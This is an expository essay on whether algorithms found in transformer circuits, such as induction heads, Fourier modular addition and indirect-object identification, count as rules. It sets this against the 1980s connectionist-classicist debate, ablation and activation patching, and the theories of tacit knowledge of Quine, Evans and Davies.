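# Whether circuits found in transformers, such as induction heads and Fourier arithmetic, count as rules

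## What connectionists denied, and what a circuit is

Connectionism is a movement in cognitive science that aims to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or weight. It developed in opposition to the classical view that the mind resembles a digital computer that processes strings of symbols according to a program (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). Connectionists of the 1980s argued that a network can behave lawfully even though no rule is written inside it.

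Since 2021, researchers have analyzed parts of transformers, the networks behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and described what they found as algorithms. Each part, called a circuit, is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. One circuit continues a repeated phrase, another does a kind of clock arithmetic, and another identifies who received the drink in a sentence about Mary and John. The question is whether these algorithms are the rules that connectionists said neural networks would not contain.

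Whether a transformer's circuits count as rules is still an open question. The weights are numbers, and nobody who has searched them has found a sentence such as "add -ed", which supports the connectionists. But researchers can write a circuit's algorithm down in a few lines, and disabling the parts thought to carry it out impairs the behaviour, which suggests that the rule was there all along. Both observations are correct, so the disagreement must be about what it takes for a system to contain a rule. On one view, a system can contain a rule that isn't written down in it. On another, which goes back to the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, circuits are tacit rules. Paul Smolensky held that rules only approximate what a network does. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suspect that today's networks fall somewhere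 between implementing traditional symbolic systems and doing away with them. They add that finding out where will take better tools and philosophical work on when one system implements another.

### The claim of 1986

Most English verbs form the past tense with an ending that has three pronunciations, as in *baked*, *bared* and *baited*. Speakers pick the right one without being able to say how. Even children do this, and a child taught the invented verb *rick* will tend to say *ricked*, a past tense they have never heard. Linguists and psychologists took this as good evidence that speakers know a rule they can't state.

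In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland asked what speakers' implicit knowledge of language consists of. They argued against what they called the explicit inaccessible rule view. It holds that the mind stores the rules of language as propositions, which the mechanisms for speaking, understanding and judging sentences then use. On this view, speakers can't state the rules only because the rules are stored in a sealed-off subsystem, or in a code that only the language system can read. People learn a language by forming hypotheses about its rules and replacing the ones that fail. Rumelhart and McClelland called this view perhaps extreme but quite clear.

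They proposed instead that the mechanisms of language work so that their performance is "characterizable by rules", while the rules are "not written in explicit form anywhere in the mechanism". They illustrated this with the honeycomb, a comparison they credit to Bates (1979). Balls of wax press against one another, and the forces between them produce the regular pattern of cells. A rule describes the pattern, but the process that makes the pattern contains no statement of the rule.

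Rumelhart and McClelland accepted that behaviour is regular, and wrote that rules characterise it fairly closely. They expected rules to be even more useful for describing how people produce, understand and judge sentences. But they doubted that rules describe behaviour exactly. An earlier network of theirs modelled how people recognise letters in briefly shown strings. It had units for letters and for whole words but none for legal letter combinations, yet it favoured letters in word-like strings such as SLET, much as people do. It favoured letters just as much in SLNT, which breaks the spelling rules, and human subjects showed the same pattern. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that in this case rules characterise even people only approximately.

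An explicit rule is stored in a system as a statement that the system consults when it acts. A tacit rule is not stored as a statement, but the causal structure that produces the behaviour mirrors the rule. Mere conformity is behaviour that fits a rule, whatever produces it.

Rumelhart and McClelland denied explicit rules and accepted conformity. Their position on tacit rules is less clear. Their chapter concludes that we can explain how children learn the past tense without treating a rule as more than "a description of the language", which sounds like mere conformity. Yet the introduction to *Psychological Processes*, the part of their book that contains the chapter, says that the network does represent the past-tense rules implicitly, in its connection strengths. The chapter also grants that the whole network is, in one sense, one large rule for turning base forms into past tenses, but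 then says that this description is not quite right either.

The wax in a honeycomb contains neither a statement of the rule nor anything that corresponds to a part or step of it. A trained network might well contain things that correspond to a rule's parts or steps, so the honeycomb does not settle the matter. Connectionists disagreed about a closely related point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes implementational connectionists, who held that the brain's network is a symbolic processor at a more abstract level of description, from radical connectionists, who wanted to remove symbolic processing from cognitive science altogether.

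### Lawful behaviour without a stored rule

Before they presented their full model, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network small enough to inspect. It has eight input units, eight output units, and a weighted connection from every input to every output. Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs, and a higher total makes the unit more likely to switch on.

The task was to learn an invented regularity, the "rule of 78". Every input pattern has one active unit from the group 1, 2, 3, one from the group 4, 5, 6, and one from the pair 7, 8. The correct output keeps the first two and replaces 7 with 8 or 8 with 7, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 such patterns. A network of this size can hold at most eight unrelated associations, but it learned all 18 because the weights needed for one pattern largely follow from those needed for the others.

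The rule is not part of the learning procedure. When an output unit is off and should be on, the procedure slightly raises the weights from the active inputs, and when the unit is on and should be off, it lowers them. After enough examples, each of the units 1 to 6 has a weight of about +60 to its own counterpart in the output and about −37 to that counterpart's rivals in the same group. For 7 and 8 the weights are about 50 in size and favour the opposite unit. The weights contain no statement, but unlike with the wax, anyone who knows the rule can find it in them, because units 1 to 6 are copied and 7 and 8 are swapped.

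The past-tense network follows the same design on a larger scale, with 460 input units and 460 output units that stand for combinations of speech sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it first on 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 420 verbs, most of them regular. Early in this second phase it began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do when they say *camed*, but more training removed the errors.

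They then tested it on 86 new verbs, 72 of them regular. For 48 of the 72, the correct past tense was the only response strong enough to count. For another 12, the network produced both the correct form and a competitor. Six verbs produced only wrong forms, and six produced no clear response. The network never chose the wrong variant of the regular ending, so it had learned the distinction between the endings of *baked*, *bared* and *baited*. It also correctly produced *wept* for *weep*, but it wrongly produced *slept* for *slip* and *membled* for *mail*.

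This was striking because one procedure handled every verb. Earlier theories needed a rule to generate *baked* and a memory to supply *took*. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, describe the network's approach as "no rule, no backup". They also review the objections, the most influential of which came from Pinker and Prince (1988). People readily form *ploamphed* from *ploamph*, which sounds like hardly any other verb, and the past-tense rule applies to a verb whatever it sounds like. The network's answers depended on how closely a verb sounded like the ones in its training, and critics traced oddities such as *toureder* for *tour* to that dependence. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that children don't apply the rule perfectly either, since young children in the classic study of invented verbs gave the regular form only 51 percent of the time. Seidenberg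 and Plaut conclude that, after 25 years, it is not clear who won the debate.

Most of the evidence in the debate was about how the network and people behaved. Rumelhart and McClelland's full network had 211,600 connections (460 × 460). They had used the eight-unit version because they could examine its weights and see why it did what it did. Circuit research tries to explain much larger networks in the same way.

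### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it acquired in training. The embedding starts off a running total at that token's position in the text, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

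vector after a layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the components have added. This lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from separate components.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. The head then scores each position so far by multiplying the matching entries of the current query and that position's key, adding up the products and dividing by a constant. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.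 The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

Queries and keys determine where an attention head gets information, and values determine what it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these two operations are separable, which is one reason individual heads are well suited to study.

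An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, which are scores for the possible next tokens, and another softmax turns these into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers have often used to study circuits, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

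A connectionist of 1986 would have recognised most of this, including the weighted sums and the training that adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error, but attention would have been less familiar. Once the past-tense network is trained, the same input units always feed the same output units with the same strength, whereas in a transformer the text affects which positions pass information to which. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to memory addressing in symbolic computers, where one item can give the location of another. If they are right, the connectionist denial is harder to defend for transformers than for the past-tense network, about which it was first made.

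### Three circuits

Elhage and colleagues likened their project to turning compiled machine code back into readable source code. Such work usually produces a circuit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to some behaviour. The nodes are the network's components, or the features they represent, and the edges are the flow of information between them. Presenting a circuit as an algorithm involves two claims, that these components produce the behaviour and that what they do amounts to certain steps, and someone could accept the first claim but reject the second.

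Three circuits are most relevant to the question of rules. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues identified such heads in small transformers without MLP layers, and found that they develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They report fully reverse-engineering its algorithm, which they call Fourier multiplication because it uses sines and cosines.

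In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word in a sentence that says Mary and John went to a shop and then ends with "John gave a drink to". This task is called indirect-object identification. The model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the researchers attribute most of this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

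### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how the model's behaviour changes. The crude way is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on that output having a typical value, and zero is not typical. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated. The average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position, but not which name it is or whether it is a repeat. To test the circuit as a whole, they ablated the attention heads outside it and compared the resulting predictions with those of the full model. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own.

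Activation patching is more selective than ablation. It replaces an activation, the output of a component on one input, with that component's output on another input, to test what the activation causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, replaced by the saved version. The researcher checks whether the logits move from Rome towards Paris, and repeats the test for each component of interest. Because both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, a shift points to components that help identify the landmark. Ablation would also flag components that only register that the text is in English.

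The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. If a researcher copies a component's activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original one, and the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary. If copying them from the original into a run on the altered prompt restores the behaviour, the component was sufficient to restore it. A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a later component gives the right answer only when two earlier ones, A and B, both supply correct input. Spoiling A then breaks the behaviour, but repairing A alone doesn't restore it. If correct input from either A or B is enough, spoiling A alone has no effect, while repairing it restores the answer. A researcher who patches in only one direction can easily miss part of such a circuit.

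This kind of redundancy occurs in real transformers. When Wang and colleagues ablated some of the heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small, other heads that normally don't contribute to the task took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this effect in which the backup replaced about 70 percent of the ablated component's contribution. In such a case, ablation still shows that the component is important, but greatly understates how important it was.

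The results also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied the measure of success and the way of altering the prompt, and found that these changes could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Patching also supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt that the researcher used. This seriously limits claims about rules, because a rule for indirect objects should apply to any sentence with an indirect object, and Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates. The problem is smaller for modular addition, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and Nanda and colleagues could test their network on every pair that they had held back from training.

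## The view that circuits are rules because a rule need not be written down

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland denied that the mind stores the rules of language as statements. Fodor and Pylyshyn, defending the classical view, replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that it had never needed such statements. They complained that connectionists always assume classical theories trace regular behaviour to explicitly encoded rules, and called this assumption simply untrue. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a circuit can be a rule even though no part of it is a sentence, and failing to find "add -ed" in a network's weights is little evidence that the network lacks that rule.

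### What a classical machine has to write down

A hard-wired adder can go through the same steps as a machine running a stored program for addition, although nothing in the adder states how to add. The stored program contains instructions such as "add the two rightmost digits" and "if the result is two or more, carry 1", which a processor fetches and carries out. The adder instead has a few logic gates for each column of binary digits. These gates receive the column's two digits and the carry from the column to the right. They output 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and they send a carry to the left if at least two are. When the adder adds 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1, the middle column does the same, and the left-hand column gives 1. The result is 100, or 4.

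In both machines, a number has to be present as a pattern of digits, one to a column, and the machine has to respond to those digits. Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same point about classical machines in general. They write that such a machine must make explicit "not its program but the symbols that it writes on its tapes". These symbols are the data structures that the machine transforms. The rules for transforming them can be in the wiring, and so can the whole program if the machine never needs to modify or examine it. For example, a classical program that parses sentences must explicitly represent the structure of each sentence, but it need not contain an explicit grammar.

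The processor in the first machine needs wired circuitry to carry out instructions. If that circuitry worked by consulting further instructions, something else would have to carry those out. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this with Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but wants every rule for drawing the conclusion added as another premise, so they never reach the conclusion. Classicists therefore agree that explicit rules can't account for all regular behaviour. They had argued among themselves for decades about which rules, if any, the mind represents explicitly.

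This makes the classical position hard to attack. Evidence that a mental process runs without explicit rules does not count against it, whereas evidence of explicit rules would, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, be very embarrassing for connectionists, whose networks by definition cannot encode and apply rules. Evidence could still count against the classical position on symbols, because Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that symbols correspond to real physical structures in the brain and that the structure of the symbols causes the behaviour.

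They illustrate this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". In the classical machine, whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on a tape, the machine writes P. The classical expression contains "A" as a part, and the same operation works on any conjunction, however complicated. The connectionist node has no such parts, and its label is there only for the reader and doesn't affect how the machine runs. The next inference of the same form would need another connection.

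### Rules as relations between variables

Marcus defines an algebraic rule in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) as a relation between variables. A variable is a place that any item of a kind can fill, and the operation is the same for each item. For example, the rule "progressive = stem + *ing*" turns *walk* into *walking* and works just as well for *outgorbachev*, a verb Marcus invented. Looking up an answer in a table does not count as following a rule, even if every entry is correct, because a table covers only the cases it already contains.

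Behaviour often doesn't show whether a system is using a rule or a memory. Marcus therefore concentrates on functions such as copying, where every new input needs a new output, so memorised answers don't help. Suppose a learner sees the strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself, and then has to respond to 1111. People answer 1111. Marcus trained a network on strings that all ended in 0, and it generally answered 1110. The network had an input unit and an output unit for each digit, and it learned by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. Backpropagation changes the weights from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, so the weights from a unit that is always off stay the same, even when those from other units change.

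Experience with the last digit on another task didn't help. Marcus trained a similar network to invert all sixteen four-digit binary strings, swapping 1s and 0s, and then to copy only the strings that ended in 0. It still could not copy 1111. He grants that the network's inference is sound given its training examples, though people make a different one.

Marcus says that some neural networks implement algebraic rules, although connectionists had offered networks as a way of eliminating such rules. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection of weight 2 doubles any number, but it could not learn an arbitrary list such as a phone book. A network with four input units, each connected only to its counterpart in the output, copies any four-digit string. It has essentially the same wiring diagram as a computer chip that copies. With other weights, the same units would produce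 an arbitrary mapping instead of following a rule. Whether a network contains rules therefore depends on its weights, and one has to examine them to find out.

Rumelhart and McClelland's eight-unit network looks fairly rule-like when its wiring is examined, since units 1 to 6 are wired to copy their inputs. But it learned the connections for each unit separately. If unit 3 had been off throughout training, the learning procedure would not have changed its weights, and the network would never have learned to copy a 3.

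### Implementing a rule and eliminating it

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), had already distinguished networks that implement rules from networks that eliminate them. In implementational connectionism, small networks carry out elementary steps, such as matching an input against memory, and the way one network feeds another follows the structure of the rule. In eliminative connectionism, nobody could find a principled match between the parts of the network and the steps of a symbolic account, though the rules might still be useful as a rough summary. No internal state would correspond to a half-finished computation, and no damage would remove just a single step. Pinker and Prince also allowed for an intermediate position, on which networks process symbols, but not the ones a linguist would have expected.

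Pinker and Prince were not persuaded by the argument that a network has no rules because nobody can point to one inside it. They observed that nobody can point to a rule in the circuit diagram of a theorem-proving computer either. But they also rejected the reply that Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network contained rules after all, since no unit or connection in it corresponds to a word, a position within a word or the regular rule. They took Rumelhart and McClelland to be offering the network in support of eliminative connectionism, and argued at length that it failed as an account of English.

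On the classicist view, therefore, a network does not implement a rule just because it behaves well. Circuit researchers can test for the signs of implementation that Pinker and Prince described. They patch an activation into another run to test for an intermediate state, and they ablate a component to test whether damage can remove a single step. Finding these signs does not yet show that the states are symbols.

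### The test for a circuit

If a rule need not be written down, a circuit can be a rule even if Rumelhart and McClelland are right that the mechanism contains no statement of the past-tense rule. Their stronger remark, that a rule may be nothing more than a description of the language, would conflict with the circuit's being a rule. The disagreement is now about the representations a circuit operates on.

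Together, Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion and Marcus's require that a circuit apply the same operation to every filler, and that the fillers be parts of representations that the system can reuse in other combinations. A system can meet one requirement without the other. Marcus's doubling network treats all numbers alike, but an activation of 0.5 has no parts with meanings of their own, so the network would not be a classical machine. A table with a separate answer for every sentence has structured entries but doesn't apply a single operation to them.

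To show that a transformer's circuit passes the test, researchers would need to vary the filler, such as a name, a number or an arbitrary token, and find that the same components do the same work. They would also need to exchange one part of an activation, leave the rest alone, and find that the output changes as it should. Labeling a component "subject" or "carry digit" in a diagram is not enough, because even an accurate label, like the one on the node "A&B", doesn't show that the circuit passes.

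### Symbolic programs compiled into a transformer

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that passes such a test, which they describe in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*. They designed a symbolic programming language and wrote compilers that turn its programs into the weights of a transformer. The network does not learn these weights from data.

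The task is to infer a pattern from a single example and apply it. If the example shows B C V D E becoming D E V B C, then F G V J K L should become J K L V F G. The letters have no meaning, so knowledge of English doesn't help. The network has to treat V as a fixed separator between two slots and swap the strings in them, even when the strings differ in length.

The program consists of 29 productions, each of which pairs a condition with an action. One production marks a symbol as a separator if it occurs in both the example's input and the new input, which picks out V. Others assign the strings between separators to slots, find the order of the slots in the example's answer, and put the new strings in that order. The compiled transformer has one layer for each production, and its residual stream at each position has a separate region for each variable, such as the symbol, its position or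 its slot. In attention, a query matches a key only if the variables named in the condition have the required values, and the value vector writes the result of the action into the residual stream.

The compiled network correctly answered all of the first 1,000 items in each of four test sets. Some of these sets had symbols not found in the training examples, or longer strings or more slots, and networks that had learned the task from examples did poorly on them. The compiled network applies the same operation to every filler, and it moves whole strings from slot to slot as reusable parts.

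Smolensky and colleagues also show that their transformers can run any program a computer can run. They can compile a program's table of instructions into the weights, with five layers for each instruction, or put the table in the network's input and use five layers repeatedly to look up the instruction that applies to the current state. The first method corresponds to the hard-wired adder and the second to the stored program. In the second, the network has an explicit rule in the full sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have called this a classical machine implemented in a network, which they had always considered possible. Rumelhart and McClelland had also accepted that possibility.

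The demonstration has two limits. First, the compiled network is not a standard transformer. Each attention head takes information from exactly one position instead of a weighted average across positions, there are no MLP layers, and every variable is reset to one definite value after each step. Second, the work addresses what a transformer can compute but not what it can learn, as Smolensky and colleagues state in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. They derive detailed hypotheses from their program about the attention patterns and vectors that a trained model should have if it works the same way, but they leave the testing to others.

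### Symbolic structure in trained networks

Several groups have since claimed to find symbolic mechanisms that training produced. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report what they call an emergent symbolic architecture in the language model Llama3-70B. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to find the value of a variable in a program without built-in symbolic operations, using its residual stream as an addressable memory.

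*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) is the most informative of these studies for the classicist's test. Its task resembles one that Marcus and colleagues gave to seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to strings with the pattern ABA, such as *ga na ga*, or to strings with the pattern ABB. Afterwards they attended longer to strings of new syllables that broke the pattern. Li and Webb's networks are given one example of either pattern, made of arbitrary tokens, followed by two new tokens that begin a second string, and have to complete that string in the same pattern.

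A transformer the size of GPT-2 small learned to do this. Three attention heads in its first layer registered whether the third token of the example repeated the first or the second. Li and Webb computed the average activation at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. While the network worked on a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average, without changing any token. The flip rate is how often this made the network switch to the answer that ABB would require. It was close to zero in networks trained on 200 examples, which had not learned to generalise at all, and 100 percent in networks trained on 100,000 or more.

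A more revealing comparison is between networks that behaved equally well. In some training sets, each token appeared only as A or only as B. Networks trained on these sets still scored near the maximum on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98 percent to almost zero. They had apparently learned which tokens go with which role instead of the pattern. Someone who saw only their answers would have credited them with the same rule as the other networks.

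Where the flip rate is high, the circuit largely meets the demand for one operation, since the same two averages work whatever the tokens are. The evidence for reusable parts is weaker. Li and Webb exchanged a signal with two possible values, which a connectionist could fairly call a feature. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine, a conjunction can contain another conjunction, and this experiment did not require such structure. Smolensky and colleagues describe a better example, from a study of an older type of network by Soulos and colleagues (2020). The network translated commands such as "jump twice after run left" into actions. When the researchers removed the contribution of "twice" from its internal vector and added that of "thrice", the network produced the correct actions for the new command. They could make several such replacements in a row.

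Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP, which has no attention, and its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as the transformer. This result weakens the suggestion that attention is what separates transformers from the networks of the 1980s. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the MLP also handled tokens in roles they had never had in training, which Marcus's networks could not do. The difference may arise because his networks had to learn about each unit separately, whereas Li and Webb's MLP uses the same learned vector for a token wherever it appears. How the MLP carries out the task is still unknown.

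Griffiths and colleagues are more cautious about what symbols explain. They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, which he called the computational level, and the representations and steps it uses to solve it, the algorithmic level. They propose that symbolic systems describe the problem, while networks approximate the solution through processes that are not symbolic. Language, code and mathematics are symbolic systems, so a network trained on them will look symbolic from its behavior whether or not its internal processes are. They write that researchers need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems, to support the claim that networks use symbols at the algorithmic level. Taylor Webb co-wrote this article and both studies of symbolic mechanisms, by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb.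 The article's position is compatible with that of the studies, because circuits are the sort of evidence that Griffiths and colleagues ask for.

Another reservation is that a symbolic description of a network may not be exact. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports implicit symbolic structure in a wide range of trained networks. It uses a method called DISCOVER, which tests how well a combination of symbols in roles can stand in for a network's internal vectors. The accuracy was usually high but not perfect. The paper's conclusion, called limitivism, is that symbols are central to how the networks work, but the networks implement symbol systems only approximately. Pinker and Prince would probably have objected to the word "implement" here, since they wrote that nobody would call a program an approximate description of what a computer does.

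The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* defends the older connectionist view on other grounds. It attributes the strength of neural networks to their ability to learn both regular and irregular structure, and points out that even mathematicians do more than manipulate symbols. That may well be true, but it bears on how much of a network's success is due to rules, and a particular circuit could still be a rule.

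In defending the classicist view, Fodor and Pylyshyn explain what it takes for a machine to contain symbols, but in their discussion of explicit rules they do not explain what makes it true that its wiring contains one program rather than another with the same outputs. For example, an adder can pass its carries along column by column or work them all out in advance, and the sums will be identical. This gap matters more for trained networks than for computers. One can consult the design of a manufactured chip or the source code of Smolensky and colleagues' transformer, but nobody designed the circuits of a trained transformer, so whatever makes one algorithm the right description of them has to be in their causal structure.

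## The view that circuits are tacit rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not say what makes one set of unwritten rules a system's own when another set would produce the same behaviour. The philosopher W. V. Quine had already raised this problem with linguists who credited speakers with unconscious rules of grammar. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered that the right set is the one whose structure matches the causes of the behaviour. Researchers can use this answer to test whether a circuit is a tacit rule.

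### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English under which exactly the same sentences are well formed. One draws on Latin grammar, and the other is a simpler system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. A school in Denmark teaches its boys English with the Latin-style grammar, and another uses Jespersen's. The boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who were taught it.

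Quine held that a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly, and guides behaviour only if it helps cause it and the people it guides know the rule and can state it. Both grammars fit the behaviour of native English speakers, much as the law of falling bodies fits the motion of a falling stone, but neither grammar guides the speakers.

Noam Chomsky and his followers held a view between fitting and guiding, that native speakers implicitly have one set of rules in mind even though they cannot state it and another set would yield the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Asking speakers whether ABC is a good sentence can't settle which grammar they have in mind, because both allow it. Linguists can't just ask which division is the real one either, because they don't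 yet know what that question means. Quine thought the evidence might come from other dispositions, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept. He allowed that such evidence could convince him, but only if someone first made the criteria clear.

The challenge applies equally to a transformer. Its outputs may fit a rule that no part of it explicitly represents, and a different rule may fit them equally well. Unless someone can supply a criterion for when a system follows a rule tacitly, we can only say that the transformer represents a rule explicitly or that its outputs merely fit one.

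### Evans's hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Evans described a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so the language has 100 sentences. For example, a refers to John, b refers to Harry, and F means "is bald", so Fa is true if John is bald.

Two theories each give the meaning of all 100 sentences in a language. The list theory has one axiom for each sentence. For example, one axiom states that Fa is true if and only if John is bald, and another that Fb is true if and only if Harry is bald. The articulated theory has only 20 axioms, one for each name and predicate. The axiom for a states that a refers to John. The axiom for F states that a sentence joining F to a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald. Together these two axioms imply the list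 theory's axiom for Fa, and the other 99 can be derived in the same way.

A speaker's reports of what the sentences mean will fit both theories. Evans proposed asking what explains the speaker's understanding. If the speaker tacitly knows the articulated theory, one internal state helps explain why they understand all ten sentences that contain a, another does the same for b, and so on, for 20 states in all. If the speaker tacitly knows the list theory, there are 100 separate states, and each explains their understanding of one sentence. Neither speaker needs to represent an axiom explicitly.

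Davies turned this into a general definition, on which a system tacitly knows a theory when the causal structure behind its behaviour mirrors the way the theory derives its results. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive several results, one mechanism must help produce all the corresponding behaviour. Davies called such a mechanism a causal common factor. He called a process causally systematic, relative to some pattern in the inputs and outputs, if a common factor explains the cases that share the pattern.

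The two structures would respond differently to ablation. Disabling the articulated speaker's state for a would remove ten of the 100 sentences. Disabling the state for F as well would bring the loss to 19, because Fa contains both a and F. In the list speaker, each disabled state would remove only one sentence. Altering a state would be even more informative than disabling it. If the articulated speaker's state for a were changed to pick out Harry, all ten sentences would change in meaning together, whereas the list speaker would need ten separate alterations. The speakers would also learn differently, since someone with the articulated structure who picks up a new name from one sentence can understand nine more without further help.

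An ablation can mislead if it damages something other than the machinery that leads from words to their meanings. A list speaker who could no longer hear the name a would also lose all ten sentences that contain it, even though 100 separate states still connected sentences with meanings. Similarly, erasing a token's embedding in a transformer will disrupt every prompt that contains the token, whatever the rest of the network does with it.

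Li and Webb's networks, which completed patterns such as ABA, are close to a real case of Quine's schoolboys. Two groups of networks fitted the same rule about equally well, but a shared internal signal for the pattern controlled the answers in only one group. This is the kind of evidence Quine wanted, except that it comes from inside the network, whereas he asked for dispositions to observable behaviour.

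On this view, a circuit can be a tacit rule without being a belief. Evans held that a belief has to be available for many different purposes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Susie believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide, and the belief might lead her to refuse the soup, keep her friends away from it or serve it to her enemies. The state that connects the name *a* with John only helps the speaker understand sentences containing *a*. Philosophers dispute whether to call such a state "knowledge", but whether it counts as a rule depends only on whether it exists and causes the behaviour.

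### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies thought that connectionist networks pass his test only approximately. His argument starts from the fact that a mechanism can respond only to the physical properties of its input, such as which units are active, and not directly to what the input means. For one mechanism to handle every input about coffee, those inputs must share a physical property that triggers it. Davies called this a syntactic property, though it has nothing to do with grammar. In written English, the shape of the word *coffee* would be such a property, because it is the same in every sentence.

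Many networks spread each concept over a large number of units, and the pattern for a concept shifts with its context. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) gives the example of "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", where a network's patterns for "coffee" are likely to differ. Davies took this point from Smolensky, who distinguished the conceptual level, where people speak of coffee, from the subconceptual level of finer-grained numerical features.

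If the inputs about coffee have no exact pattern in common, no mechanism can respond to exactly those inputs, and the network will process each of them a little differently. Passing through the same weights does not give them a mechanism of their own, because every other input passes through those weights too. Davies therefore concluded in 1989 that descriptions of networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true. He considered this a difficulty for connectionism as a theory of the mind, because if some human thinking is strictly systematic, networks of this kind do not fully explain it.

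Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. A table has a separate entry for each case, so it contains no causal common factor. On a strict reading of the criterion, a distributed network contains none either. Yet the two plainly differ in how they handle new cases. Rumelhart and McClelland's network got most new regular verbs right, whereas a table of its training verbs would have had no entry for them.

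Schröder proposed a modified criterion that relates rules to dispositions, many of which can have the same physical basis. A diamond's structure, for example, makes it both hard and good at conducting heat. He also argued that implicit rules might be psychologically real even if no single rule has effects of its own. Distributed networks could then count as having rules, but researchers could not ablate one rule and leave the others intact, so they would lose their best way of telling rival rules apart.

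It seems better to keep Davies's test and let systems pass it to different degrees, as his word "approximately" suggests. Suppose that disabling one component of a network badly impaired its handling of nine of the ten sentences containing a and barely affected the other 90. That network would be much closer to the articulated theory than to the list, though the match is imperfect. This leaves open how imperfect the match can be before a system no longer counts as having a rule, but Schröder's objection is a good reason not to treat every imperfect system as a table.

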